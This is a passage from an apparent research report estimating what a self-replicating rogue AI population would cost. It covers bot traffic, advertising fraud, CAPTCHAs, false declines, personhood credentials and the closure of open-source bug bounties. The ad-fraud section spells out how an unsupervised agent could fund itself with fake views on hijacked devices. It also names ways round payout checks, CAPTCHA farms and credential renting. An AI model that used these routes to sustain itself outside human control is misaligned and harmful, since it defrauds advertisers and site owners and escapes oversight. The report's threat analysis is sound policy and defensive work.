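| Thales | All requests to its customers, including those between programs | 2025 | 53% |
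| HUMAN Security | Traffic it observes, mostly its customers' | 2025 | About 50% |
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages | 2025 | About 57% |
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | All requests, including images and scripts | June 2026 | 34.8% |

Cloudflare carries traffic for millions of websites, and both of its figures for June 2026 cover the same network. When a person opens a page, the browser also fetches the page's images and scripts, while many bots fetch only the text. The two figures are consistent if humans make about 2.5 times as many requests per page as bots do. The figure for all requests comes from *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also argues that security firms report higher bot shares because they protect login pages and checkouts, where bots concentrate.

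PPC Land reports that humans made only 43.5% of page requests on Cloudflare's network over 2025, so bots were already ahead when Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, presented the 57.5% as the moment they overtook humans (Tech Times, *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online*, 2026). The two figures are only roughly comparable because Cloudflare changed its categories in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In Thales's longer series, bots made up 46% of traffic in 2015, fell to 37% in 2019 and then rose to 53%.

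The share also depends on which bots are counted. Cloudflare (2025) attributed 4.2% of page requests to AI bots and another 4.5% to Google's main crawler, which serves both search and AI training. HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents acting for users grew 7,851% in a year but was still only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* quotes HUMAN Security's chief executive as saying that agents made up about 2% of all the traffic the company observed, which is hard to reconcile with 1.7% of AI-driven traffic alone.

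Estimates of malicious traffic differ even more. Thales attributes 40% of all traffic to bad bots, a category that includes scrapers, which copy prices and other content. Cloudflare blocked or restricted only 6% of the traffic on its network, including some non-malicious traffic that customers had asked it to keep out.

Akamai, another company that carries web traffic, has published two figures that are hard to reconcile. *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) reports that AI bots make up nearly 1% of bot traffic, while *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026) reports that they made up 47.9% of all traffic to commerce sites as of December 2025. The second figure may instead be the share of AI bot traffic that goes to commerce sites.

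All four companies sell protection against bots, so they benefit from alarming figures. Cloudflare also handles the payments when a website charges crawlers for access. Academic researchers have no such interest, but their measurements have a gap because they usually study the web with automated browsers, which many sites block. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) surveyed 81 papers from leading venues and found that 83% did not mention this problem.

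None of these figures would reveal a rogue population. If each of the 100,000 instances in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* sent one request a second to sites on Cloudflare's network, which handled 81 million requests a second in 2025, they would add about 0.1% to its traffic. By comparison, the bot share of all requests on that network jumped by about two percentage points overnight on 24 September 2026, probably because Cloudflare had changed how it classifies traffic. Instances could send far more requests by writing simple programs to run on hijacked devices, but they would have little reason to send traffic that earned them nothing.

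### How a fake audience earns money

Advertising fraud turns automated visits into income in four steps:

1. The fraudster sets up a website or app and sends it visitors. These may be programs on rented servers or hijacked devices whose owners notice nothing.
2. Each time a page loads, an advertising exchange auctions the empty slot on it. Advertisers' software bids within a fraction of a second, based on what it can learn about the visitor.
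3. The winning ad loads, and a measurement program records a view. If the advertiser pays by the click, the fake visitor also clicks.
4. The advertiser pays for the recorded views or clicks. The money passes through buying platforms, exchanges and ad networks, each of which keeps a cut, and the fraudster receives the rest as the site's owner.

Advertising fraud suits an agent with no human partner because the agent does not have to win anyone's trust, and no individual victim has to authorise a payment. The agent can also use devices unsuitable for mining or inference. If an advertiser pays $10 per thousand views and half of that reaches the site's owner, an agent that costs $168 a week to run would need 33,600 fake views a week to support itself. Spread over 100 hijacked devices, that is 48 views a day from each, which is no more than many people generate.

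Getting paid is the main obstacle, as it is for scams. An ad network normally requires a named account holder and a bank account. An agent could use a false identity, look for a network that pays in cryptocurrency, or sell visits to website owners who already have accounts. AI agents already do some of this work for people. HUMAN Security observed copies of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, sending websites visits that were falsely tagged as coming from social media.

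### Why middlemen have little reason to catch it

A middleman that takes a percentage of each ad sale also earns money on fake views. If it rejects a fake view, it immediately loses its cut, while the advertiser gets most of the benefit. It still has some reason to reject fake views, because advertisers may leave a network with a bad reputation, but they first have to notice the fraud.

The best recent evidence comes from Chinese phone apps. In *When Ad Networks Misbehave*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied full-screen ads that appear when an app starts. Some of these ads open the advertiser's page when the user shakes the phone. The ad network supplies the code that determines what counts as a shake and reports the event for billing. In one popular app, the code was so sensitive that ads opened while the phone lay still on a table.

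The code also made the problem hard to find. In that app, the ads did not appear on an ordinary simulated phone, so the researchers built one with realistic movements and a history of use. They tested 31,823 apps from four app stores and found such ads in 1.7% to 5.0% of each store's apps. They examined 100 of those apps by hand, and in every case the cause was the ad network's code, not the app developer's.

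One of China's largest advertisers had noticed large inconsistencies in its figures for how many people acted after seeing an ad. After an investigation with the researchers, two leading ad networks admitted faking the interest of real people. One repaid 4 million yuan (about $600,000), or 18% of the fees it had received from the advertiser over the period. Because the people were real, the case is little evidence of how many bots view ads. But it does show how weak the incentives against fraud are if a network that gets caught only has to return the money, since it still profits from any fraud that goes undetected.

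### What click fraud earned a botnet

*Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018) compares four ways of making money from hijacked computers. Its example of click fraud is ZeroAccess, a botnet of 140,000 machines that cost advertisers an estimated $900,000 a day. The last column below shows the paper's revenue figures divided by the number of machines.

| Use of the botnet | Machines | Monthly revenue | Revenue per machine |
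|---|---|---|---|
| Overloading websites for paying customers | 30,000 | $26,000 | $0.87 |
| Spam | 10,000 | $300,000 | $30 |
| Click fraud | 140,000 | Under $25 million | Under $179 |
| Bank fraud | 30,000 | $18.8 million | $627 |

The click fraud figure is close to 30 days of advertisers' losses, so it seems to be based on the assumption that the botnet's owners received nearly everything advertisers paid. Their real income must have been lower, because the middlemen took their share first.

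Costs were tiny by comparison. Putman and colleagues estimate that infecting each machine cost about nine cents, or $13,090 in total. The malware cost $5,000 to $10,000, and hosting cost less than $70 a month. The largest expense was the 3% fee for moving the money, which came to $750,000 a month, or about 97% of all costs. These prices are from the early 2010s, but a rogue AI would probably also spend almost nothing on fake visits and much more on receiving the money.

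The externality ratio is fairly low if it counts only the advertisers' loss. If half the payment reaches the fraudster, advertisers lose $2 for every dollar the fraudster gains, and the other dollar goes to the middlemen. The ratio is higher if it also counts the cost of fraud detection and of bad decisions based on false figures.

### Why estimates of the total differ

Estimates of the cost of advertising fraud differ more than tenfold. In 2019 the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, and White Ops, a firm that sold bot detection, estimated that bots would cost advertisers $5.8 billion that year. Juniper Research, a consultancy, estimated that advertising fraud cost $84 billion in 2023, or 22% of online advertising spending.

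Growth in advertising explains little of this gap. Juniper's figures imply total spending of about $380 billion, and $5.8 billion would be only 1.5% of that. The choice of advertisers and the definition of a loss matter more. The association audited real campaigns by its members, who tend to be large companies that can afford to screen their traffic. It also counted only the fraud that advertisers paid for. Attempted fraud was much more common, at 20% to 35% of ad views, so an estimate that treated every attempt as a loss would be close to Juniper's 22%.

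The association's estimate is better supported because it is based on measurement, but it is old, and it misses any bot that passed for human. The 18% refund in China does not support the higher estimate, because it concerns one network that an advertiser already had reason to suspect.

### An advertiser's cost per human view

If an advertiser pays P per thousand recorded views and a share f of them is fake, the real price of a thousand human views is

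P / (1 − f)

| Share of fake views | Cost per thousand human views at P = $10 |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | $10.15 |
| 10% | $11.11 |
| 22% | $12.82 |
| 50% | $20.00 |

The last row does not follow from the claim that bots are half of all traffic, because most crawlers load no ads and advertisers can refuse to pay for traffic from bots that identify themselves.

Fake views also lead advertisers to spend money in the wrong places. Suppose an honest site charges $10 per thousand views, 5% of which are fake, while a fraudulent site charges $8 per thousand, 30% of which are fake. A thousand human views cost $10.53 on the honest site and $11.43 on the fraudulent one. An advertiser who sees only the listed prices will choose the fraudulent site and pay 9% more per human view, and the honest site will lose the sale.

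Advertisers may eventually learn the average share of fake views and bid less for all views. If that share were 20%, they would pay $8 per thousand recorded views instead of $10, and human views would again cost them $10 per thousand. Honest sites would then bear the loss, because advertisers couldn't tell them from the rest.

### The cost of serving bots

Websites pay for the servers and bandwidth that bots use. The best-documented case is the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Tech Times reports that the foundation's bandwidth use for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of programs collecting AI training data. Bots made about 35% of page views but caused 65% of the most expensive traffic. Each bot page view therefore caused about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a human one. Human readers mostly want popular pages, which the foundation keeps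 on servers close to them, while bots also request obscure pages that come from its main data centres.

Small organisations can suffer more from automated traffic. The Community Science Institute publishes data on water quality in New York State. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI bots and other crawlers generated 80–95% of the traffic to the institute's site and slowed it down for human visitors.

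Site owners used to tolerate crawlers because search engines sent them readers. In the third quarter of 2026, Google crawled about 5 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while Anthropic crawled 988 and Perplexity 1,083. A rogue agent would send no visitors, but it would have little reason to copy whole archives. A rogue population would therefore probably add less to server bills than companies that train AI models already do.

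Some automated requests cost a business much more than a page view does. Thales describes a health insurer that texted a code to anyone who registered or logged in. Bots created accounts with temporary or invalid email addresses and kept requesting codes, which cost the insurer about $300,000 in 20 days. In this kind of fraud, the attacker typically gets a share of the message fees from a phone company, so a rogue agent would need a phone company as a partner to profit from it.

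### Fake reviews, accounts and demand

Fake accounts can also make a product or a person look more popular than they are. If a product has 50 genuine reviews averaging 3.5 stars, another 20 five-star reviews raise the average to 3.9. An AI model can write 20 different reviews for a few cents. The accounts cost more, at least on platforms that check them. Scammers pay $70 to $100 for a social media profile with a bought identity. At that price, 20 accounts would cost $1,400 to $2,000, although an agent could reuse them for other products.

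A seller who buys fake reviews gains sales, but shoppers get a worse product and honest competitors lose business. Much of this loss is indirect, and few shoppers learn that a fake review misled them. Once people know fake reviews are common, they also trust genuine ones less, which makes it harder for a good new product to find customers.

Bots also distort the figures that companies use to run their business. Thales describes bots that check fares so often that airlines misjudge demand when they set prices. Others hold seats or fill shopping baskets without buying, so that real customers find nothing available. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites a warning from the marketing firm Seer Interactive that AI agents browsing for their users can inflate measures of visitor engagement. Most of those agents do what their users want. Likewise, the rogue agents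 that did the most damage to such figures might only be looking for something to buy or steal, with no intention of deceiving anyone about demand.

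## What bot defences cost legitimate users

A website that cannot tell a rogue agent from a customer has to test both. The tests take people's time, drive some of them away and lock others out by mistake. Websites already test visitors because of ordinary bots, so a rogue AI population would add to this burden only if it led websites to test more people or use stricter tests.

### From puzzles to proof of personhood

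The main defences, from least to most intrusive, are:

- Puzzles, called CAPTCHAs, ask the visitor to do something like pick out every photo of a bus. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the original idea as economic: the task should be cheap for a person and expensive for software.
- Behavioural scoring rates visitors on signs such as mouse movements, cookies and browser settings. Google's reCAPTCHA, the most common system, shows a puzzle mainly to visitors who look suspicious.
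- Device attestation uses a cryptographic signature to show that a phone is genuine and runs approved software. Google is trying out a version in which the visitor scans a QR code with a phone.
- Phone and document checks ask for a code sent to a phone number, or for a photo of an identity document.
- Personhood credentials prove that the holder is a real and distinct person without revealing who. Getting one may take an iris scan or a visit to an office, though using it afterwards gives little away.

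### Adding up the cost

The yearly cost to legitimate users and the businesses they deal with is

C = N × s × v + A × a + W × w

Here N is the number of challenges, s the average time each one takes, and v the value of that time. A is the number of transactions that people abandon and a the average loss from each. W is the number of wrongful refusals and w the average loss from each.

Suppose a shop shows a million CAPTCHAs a year, each takes 10.4 seconds, and time is worth $25 an hour, as in the spam estimates. Customers then spend about 2,900 hours on them, worth $72,000. If 1% of customers give up, at a loss of $20 each, and the shop wrongly refuses another 0.1%, at a loss of $50 each, that adds $200,000 and $50,000. The shares and losses are invented, but they illustrate how losing a few customers can cost more than the time everyone else spends. The shop also has little reason to count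 the $72,000, because its customers bear it.

### Hours spent on CAPTCHAs

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds that popular websites use. The table compares the participants' results with those of bots in earlier research.

| Type | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Bots, seconds | Bots, accuracy |
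|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Slider puzzle | 28–30 | Unknown | 5.3 | 96% |

The text row understates how well people did, because it measures how often they agreed with each other and counts a difference in capitalization as a disagreement.

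Of 574 people who started a follow-up study, 174 (30%) quit. People who thought they were testing account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as people who knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. But everyone faced ten CAPTCHAs for a small payment, and the study had no comparison group without CAPTCHAs. A shop that shows one CAPTCHA to people who want to buy something would probably lose far fewer than 30% of them.

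The best-known estimate of the total time comes from a second study at the University of California, Irvine, *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023). It timed 3,625 people, mostly students, who were creating university accounts or recovering passwords and did not know about the study. The checkbox took 1.85 seconds on average and the images 10.4 seconds. The overall average was 3.53 seconds because most people saw only the checkbox.

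"Dazed & Confused: A Large-Scale Real-World User Study of reCAPTCHAv2" estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA since 2009, worth $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. They spent about 497 million of those hours on the distorted-text tests that Google used until 2014, which took 9.8 seconds each. They spent the other 322 million hours on the newer version over nine years.

Both parts assume a constant 100 million reCAPTCHAs a day. That number comes from a 2010 report of daily users, and use may well have grown a lot since. The students were also young and quick. With times closer to those in the first study (4 seconds for the checkbox and 20 for images), the average would be about 7 seconds, twice as long.

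Only the newer version counts towards the annual cost. It takes up 36 million hours of users' time a year, worth about $0.9 billion at $25 an hour, or $1.8 billion at the slower speeds. If rogue agents led websites to show twice as many challenges, this cost would roughly double.

### How well AI passes the tests

AI now does about as well as people on the most common puzzles. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports AI accuracy of 85.4% on reCAPTCHA images. In the two Irvine studies, people passed 81% and 93% of image challenges. The comparison is rough because the AI was tested on a stored set of images and the people on live challenges.

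General-purpose models do less well on puzzles that require dragging, rotating or precise clicking. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% of the tests, and the others passed between 9% and 74%. Success rates fell when the page was cluttered or when the test also checked how the model had reached its answer. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 94.1% of them, and three commercial models solved 49% to 69%. Training on similar puzzles raised the success rate of an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters from 11.4% to 71.7%. Zhou and Freeman got a model of that size running on most of the hardware they tried.

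All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, but newer models also get stuck. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) quotes an account of a Claude model that had to find the odd shape out. The model, which is powerful enough that Anthropic restricts access to it, went over the same images repeatedly until the challenge expired.

An attacker does not need to solve CAPTCHAs as well as people do, though. An agent that passes half the time needs two attempts on average, unless the site blocks it after a failure. It can also pay a CAPTCHA farm, where people solve puzzles for low wages. Salman and Bicakci cite a cost of 2.4 cents per puzzle for an earlier AI solver. The 10.4 seconds an honest visitor spends are worth about 7 cents, so a test meant to burden software more than people costs a person about three times as much.

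Even so, 2.4 cents is enough to stop some abuse. Solving a CAPTCHA is not worth it for a fake ad view that earns half a cent, but it easily is for an account used to run scams. CAPTCHAs therefore still protect against high-volume, low-value traffic but do little against an agent that needs only a few accounts.

Newer tests are not obviously better. Google is testing a check that asks visitors to make hand gestures at a webcam (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants you to prove you're human*). Testers beat it with a stock photo, according to *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (James, 2026).

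### Honest users who get blocked

If a service has 10 million honest users and wrongly flags 1% of them as bots, it blocks 100,000 people, regardless of how many bots it catches. The table assumes it also catches 95% of bot accounts.

| Bot accounts | Bots blocked | People blocked | People as a share of all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 100,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 | 51% |
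| 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 100,000 | 10% |

If bots are rare, even a fairly accurate test blocks more people than bots, which is known as the base-rate problem. Bots make about half of all web page requests, but they may hold a much smaller share of accounts, because one bot can make many requests. With 10,000 bot accounts, the test is worthwhile only if a bot does more than ten times as much harm as blocking a person.

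The harm a small rogue population caused legitimate users would depend largely on how services reacted. If a service with 10 million legitimate users tightened its bot test, and the share of them it wrongly blocked rose from 1% to 2%, it would block another 100,000 people, even if only a few thousand new bots had arrived.

If each service wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate users, and the services made their mistakes independently, someone who used 20 of them would have an 18% chance of being blocked by at least one. But many services buy the same detection software, so the same people probably get blocked repeatedly.

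A wrongful block can cause a legitimate user serious problems. Google has admitted locking people out of Gmail, Photos and Drive by mistake, and its chief executive promised an easier way back in by text message, according to TechRadar's *Google admits ‘false positive’ account lockouts*. Someone who loses an email account may also be unable to reset the passwords for their other accounts.

### Declined payments

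Online shops make the same kind of mistake when they refuse a legitimate order because they suspect fraud. Signifyd, which sells fraud protection, cites estimates by the research firm Datos Insights that shops wrongly decline 1.51% of orders and will lose $231 billion this way in 2026. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, 65% of merchants put their own rate between 2% and 10%, mostly towards the lower end, and Visa thinks the rate may be rising. PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Say False Declines Cost Them Sales* gives a much lower figure for lost revenue, $50 billion.

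Merchants rarely find out whether an order they refused was legitimate, so the rates are partly guesswork. The $231 billion also looks too high. If it were 1.51% of all orders by value, those orders would total $15.3 trillion, well above the usual estimates of worldwide online retail sales. The gap may arise because shops refuse large orders more often, or because the $231 billion includes later purchases lost when annoyed customers left.

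Lost revenue also overstates the loss to society, because many refused customers buy the same thing elsewhere. Suppose half of them do, and the other half's purchases would have left merchants and customers better off by a combined 30% of the price. With these invented shares, $50 billion of refused orders would be a real loss of $7.5 billion, which is still several times the value of the time people spend on reCAPTCHA.

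### Who has the most trouble

Blind people often have to use audio CAPTCHAs. An earlier study that Searles and colleagues cite found that these took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for distorted text. Age has a smaller effect, since solving times in Searles and colleagues' own study rose by 0.09 seconds per year of age. At that rate, a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds more than a 20-year-old.

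Google's hand-gesture check switches to visual and audio challenges for anyone who cannot do it. But agents can ask for these alternatives too, and as early as 2017 researchers built software that solved 85% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges. Removing the alternatives would close that route to agents, but it would also shut out the people who need them. Sites will face this choice as long as the test depends on a task that some people cannot do.

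Device attestation can exclude people with old or unusual phones. Google's QR check needs a recent version of Google Play Services on Android, so phones without Google's software fail it by default, according to Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026). Many owners removed that software to avoid tracking. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, Doctorow (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that companies will be able to block independent versions of Android. For now the check is experimental, and Google still offers visual and audio challenges as alternatives. Attestation also doesn't prove that a person is using the phone, since an AI agent could operate a genuine one.

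Behavioural scoring works against people who delete their cookies, because they have less history to show that they are human. Anecdotal evidence suggests that users of Tor, a browser that hides its users' locations, get more CAPTCHAs, and harder ones.

Someone with no identity document cannot pass a document check, whereas scammers can buy a social media profile with someone else's identity for $70 to $100. The check may therefore shut honest people without documents out of the service entirely, while costing criminals only a little money.

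A newer problem is that bot defences also block the AI agents that people use legitimately. A test that stops a rogue agent from opening an account also stops an agent sent to book someone's train ticket. Only 19% of the merchants in Visa's survey could accept payments from customers' AI agents, though another 63% were planning or building a way to do so. Refusing all software will do more harm to legitimate users as they come to rely more on agents.

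### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that would not get weaker as AI improves. It relies on cryptography and on a check that someone is a real person, which can take place offline. A later design study, also called *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes a system in which an issuer, which could be a government or another trusted institution, checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. When the user joins a service, their phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The service can then limit each person to one account without learning their name.

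The credential limits how many accounts anyone can open, but it does not detect AI. The limit matters most against a population that can copy itself. To give each of the 100,000 instances in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* an account on a service, the population would need 100,000 people's credentials. With the credential, honest users could skip the puzzles and would reveal less than they do by uploading a passport.

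Credential renting is probably the most serious weakness. If 1% of 10 million holders were willing to rent out their credentials for $20 each, $2 million would cover all 100,000 instances. That is a significant expense for agents that barely cover their running costs, but not for successful scammers. Thieves could also steal credentials from phones, or pay poor people to sign up. DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots* links to a report that hustlers exploited homeless people to game the eye-scanning stations of Worldcoin, the largest project of this kind.

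Privacy depends on the issuer as well as on the cryptography. An issuer that keeps iris scans could leak them, and nobody can change their irises afterwards. If proving personhood becomes easy, websites may demand it for things people can now do anonymously, such as reading the news. Anyone who cannot get a credential, or does not want one, would then lose access to far more than they do today. Having several issuers would help, but it would also let one person collect several credentials.

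World, formerly Worldcoin, announced new and expanded integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify in April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Tinder users can display a "verified human" badge, and musicians can reserve concert tickets for verified people. But World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, so a service that required its credential would turn away most of its customers. If the credential is optional, the service still has to deal with bots that don't have it.

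World has also released AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their credential to an AI agent. This could help people who use agents that websites now refuse. But if the owner lost control of the agent, it would be a rogue AI with a valid proof of personhood. A service could block the credential, but that might lock out the owner too.

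## Withdrawal from open systems

A website or project that cannot afford to check every stranger can stop dealing with strangers altogether. No crime statistic includes the resulting loss, because nobody has a theft to report. The withdrawal usually happens in four steps:

1. Producing a plausible submission, such as a bug report or a short story, becomes cheap.
2. Reviewing one costs as much as before, because a person still has to work out whether it is any good.
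3. Submissions arrive faster than the reviewers can read them, and good ones wait in the same queue as bad ones.
4. The owner closes the channel or admits only people it already knows.

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes this happening to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The maintainers who look after a project are often volunteers, and they review what outsiders submit.

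If a share q of submissions is good, each good one is worth B to the project, and reviewing any submission costs r, the channel is worth keeping open only while

q × B > r

Suppose a genuine report of a security flaw is worth $5,000 to a project and checking any report costs $360 (both figures are invented). The project then gains from reading reports only if more than 7.2% of them are genuine.

### Bug reports to curl

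The best-documented case is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. According to *curl bug-bounty stats*, 15.4% of the first 477 reports were genuine. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the share was only about 5% in the first half of 2025. About 20% of the reports were AI slop, meaning worthless AI-generated text. He suspected that AI had a part in many of the others, but people were also writing more bad reports themselves.

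Each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours. One report in 20 described a genuine flaw, so each flaw required 30 to 240 person-hours of work. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier for security work, that labour would cost $1,800 to $14,400, while the average reward was $1,220.

A rogue AI could have paid its running costs with such rewards if it had got past the payment checks. One reward would have covered about seven weeks at $168 a week. If the AI had needed 20 reports to earn one, it would have used up $1.50 to $12 of the maintainers' time for every dollar it received.

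curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026, a month in which seven reports arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*.

| Period | Reports | Genuine | What curl did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years of the bounty | About 6 a month | 15.4% | Paid rewards |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Kept paying |
| January 2026 | 20 in the first few weeks | Unknown | Stopped paying |
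| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% | Accepted unpaid reports |
| July 2026 | Almost none | Unknown | Refused all reports |
| Mid-October 2026 | About 10 a day | Unknown | Moved minor reports into the open |

The made-up reports almost disappeared after the rewards ended, but the total number of reports kept rising. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes the new reports as mostly accurate, and maintainers of Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same change. The four steps above therefore explain curl's troubles only up to early 2026. After that, curl had more accurate reports than it could handle. If each still took 1.5 to 12 hours, ten a day would take 15 to 120 hours of daily work from a security team that had seven members in 2025.

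Maintainers can't simply reject such reports, because a flaw is no less dangerous when AI finds it (Stenberg 2026, *ignore the slop*). But not every true report matters much. In November, an AI scan that curl had signed up for produced 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*) counted 36 as ordinary bugs, and only about one in nine was a real vulnerability.

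curl's latest response was to open up. Since 26 October it has asked people to report minor flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help with them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

### Rewards and contributions elsewhere

curl was an extreme case in 2025, when reports to comparable programmes such as those for Ruby and Rails stayed mostly flat. In 2026 the closures spread. The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that paid for flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped taking submissions on 27 March. HackerOne (2026), the company that runs it, explained that AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* describes one consequence: a project with no stated problem of its own had to stop paying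 rewards because the fund had supplied the money.

On 1 October Google suspended its own bounty for open-source software until 2027. The company said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). curl had seen hardly any fake reports since the spring. This may be because Google still offered up to $31,337 for a report, while curl offered nothing.

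Projects have also restricted code contributions from outsiders. GitHub lets them accept proposed changes only from existing collaborators, and since June has let them cap how many each outsider can have open at once. curl lowered its cap to two in October (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). On 11 November, Open Source Says No, a site that tracks policies on AI contributions, listed 22 projects that banned AI-generated work. Nine days later, Chiang (2026) counted 24 bans among the site's 221 projects, or 11%, in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*. Most of the others accept AI-assisted work on conditions, such as disclosure.

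The makers of Godot, a free engine for building video games, will now take only "human-authored" code, Barovic (2026) reports in *Slay the Spire 2 engine creators will allow only 'human-authored' code*. One reason, besides the workload, is that comments on an AI's code don't train anyone. Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) explains that reviewers put up with tedious work partly because their comments teach newcomers, some of whom later become reviewers.

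### Magazines, archives and social networks

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in under three weeks. The editor reopened them the following month. In October 2025 arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. AI had made such papers quick to write, and arXiv relies on volunteer moderators.

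Login requirements are harder to interpret. At the end of June 2023, Twitter hid all posts from people who had not logged in, a rule it relaxed within days. Its owner, Elon Musk, blamed companies that were copying its data. But Twitter had begun charging for access to that data that year, so it also had a commercial reason to stop free copying.

### Restrictions on crawlers

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, examined the sites behind C4, a large collection of web text for training AI. Within about a year, robots.txt files had put more than 5% of all the text in C4 completely off limits, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4 and sometimes contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

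The restrictions were also uneven. Among sites that blocked any of the AI organisations in the study, 91.5% blocked OpenAI and 83.4% blocked Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive also serves researchers. Many did not block Google, Meta or Cohere, probably in some cases because administrators did not know about their crawlers.

A later study, *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), examined a dataset drawn from Common Crawl and found that 353,000 of the sites' robots.txt files named Common Crawl's crawler. Since that crawler obeys robots.txt, the owners probably added those entries after it had copied their pages. The two studies used different samples, so their results can't be combined into a growth rate.

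Publishers' use of robots.txt to block AI crawlers has little to do with rogue AI. Many publishers object to companies training on their work without permission, and some want to sell those companies a licence. A rogue agent would ignore robots.txt, which is only a request. To keep it out, a site would need a login or a bot test, which would also get in the way of human readers.

### The market for lemons

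In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how dishonest sellers can drive out honest ones. Buyers of used cars can't tell a good car from a lemon, so they offer a price for average quality. Owners of the best cars refuse to sell at that price. Their departure lowers the average quality, so buyers offer less, and more owners leave.

The same reasoning applies to an online marketplace. Suppose 1,000 honest sellers each have one item that buyers value at $100. The cost of supplying it varies by seller, spread evenly from $40 to $100. Fraudulent sellers take the money and send nothing. Buyers know how common fraud is but can't tell who is honest, so they pay $100 times the share of sellers who are honest.

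| Fraudulent sellers | Honest sellers who stay | Fraudulent share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | $100 |
| 50 | 914 | 5% | $95 |
| 100 | 819 | 11% | $89 |
| 200 | 563 | 26% | $74 |
| 225 | 400 | 36% | $64 |
| 230 | 0 | 100% | $0 |

The first 100 fraudulent sellers drive out 181 honest ones, the next 100 drive out 256, and just 30 more drive out everyone who is left. By then buyers have stopped paying, so recorded fraud falls to zero, but the market has lost all $30,000 of the gains from honest trade in this example.

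Messages from strangers work in a similar way. If answering one takes a minute, worth about 42 cents at $25 an hour, and an honest message is worth $2 to the recipient, answering is worthwhile only when at least 21% of the messages are honest. When the share is lower, recipients stop answering strangers altogether, including the honest ones.

A small rogue population could therefore badly damage a market that was already close to its limit while barely affecting a healthy one. *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023), an essay from the American think tank FAI, describes a similar hypothetical scenario, an "agentic tragedy of the commons" in which a small minority who release harmful agents are enough to spoil things for everyone. The essay includes no data.

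Few real markets collapse as the table suggests, because buyers can usually learn something about sellers. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. Online marketplaces add refunds and ratings, although fake reviews make ratings less useful.

### Evidence on trust

In a 2015 survey for the US Department of Commerce, 45% of households that used the internet said worries about privacy or security had kept them from doing something online in the past year, such as shopping, banking or posting an opinion. The figure does not measure how much less they bought as a result, since someone who avoids one online shop may buy the same thing from another, or in person.

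Comparing trusting people with distrustful ones does not show whether distrust makes people shop less. Trusting people may shop more because they are younger or richer. They may also have become trusting because they shop a lot and nothing has gone wrong.

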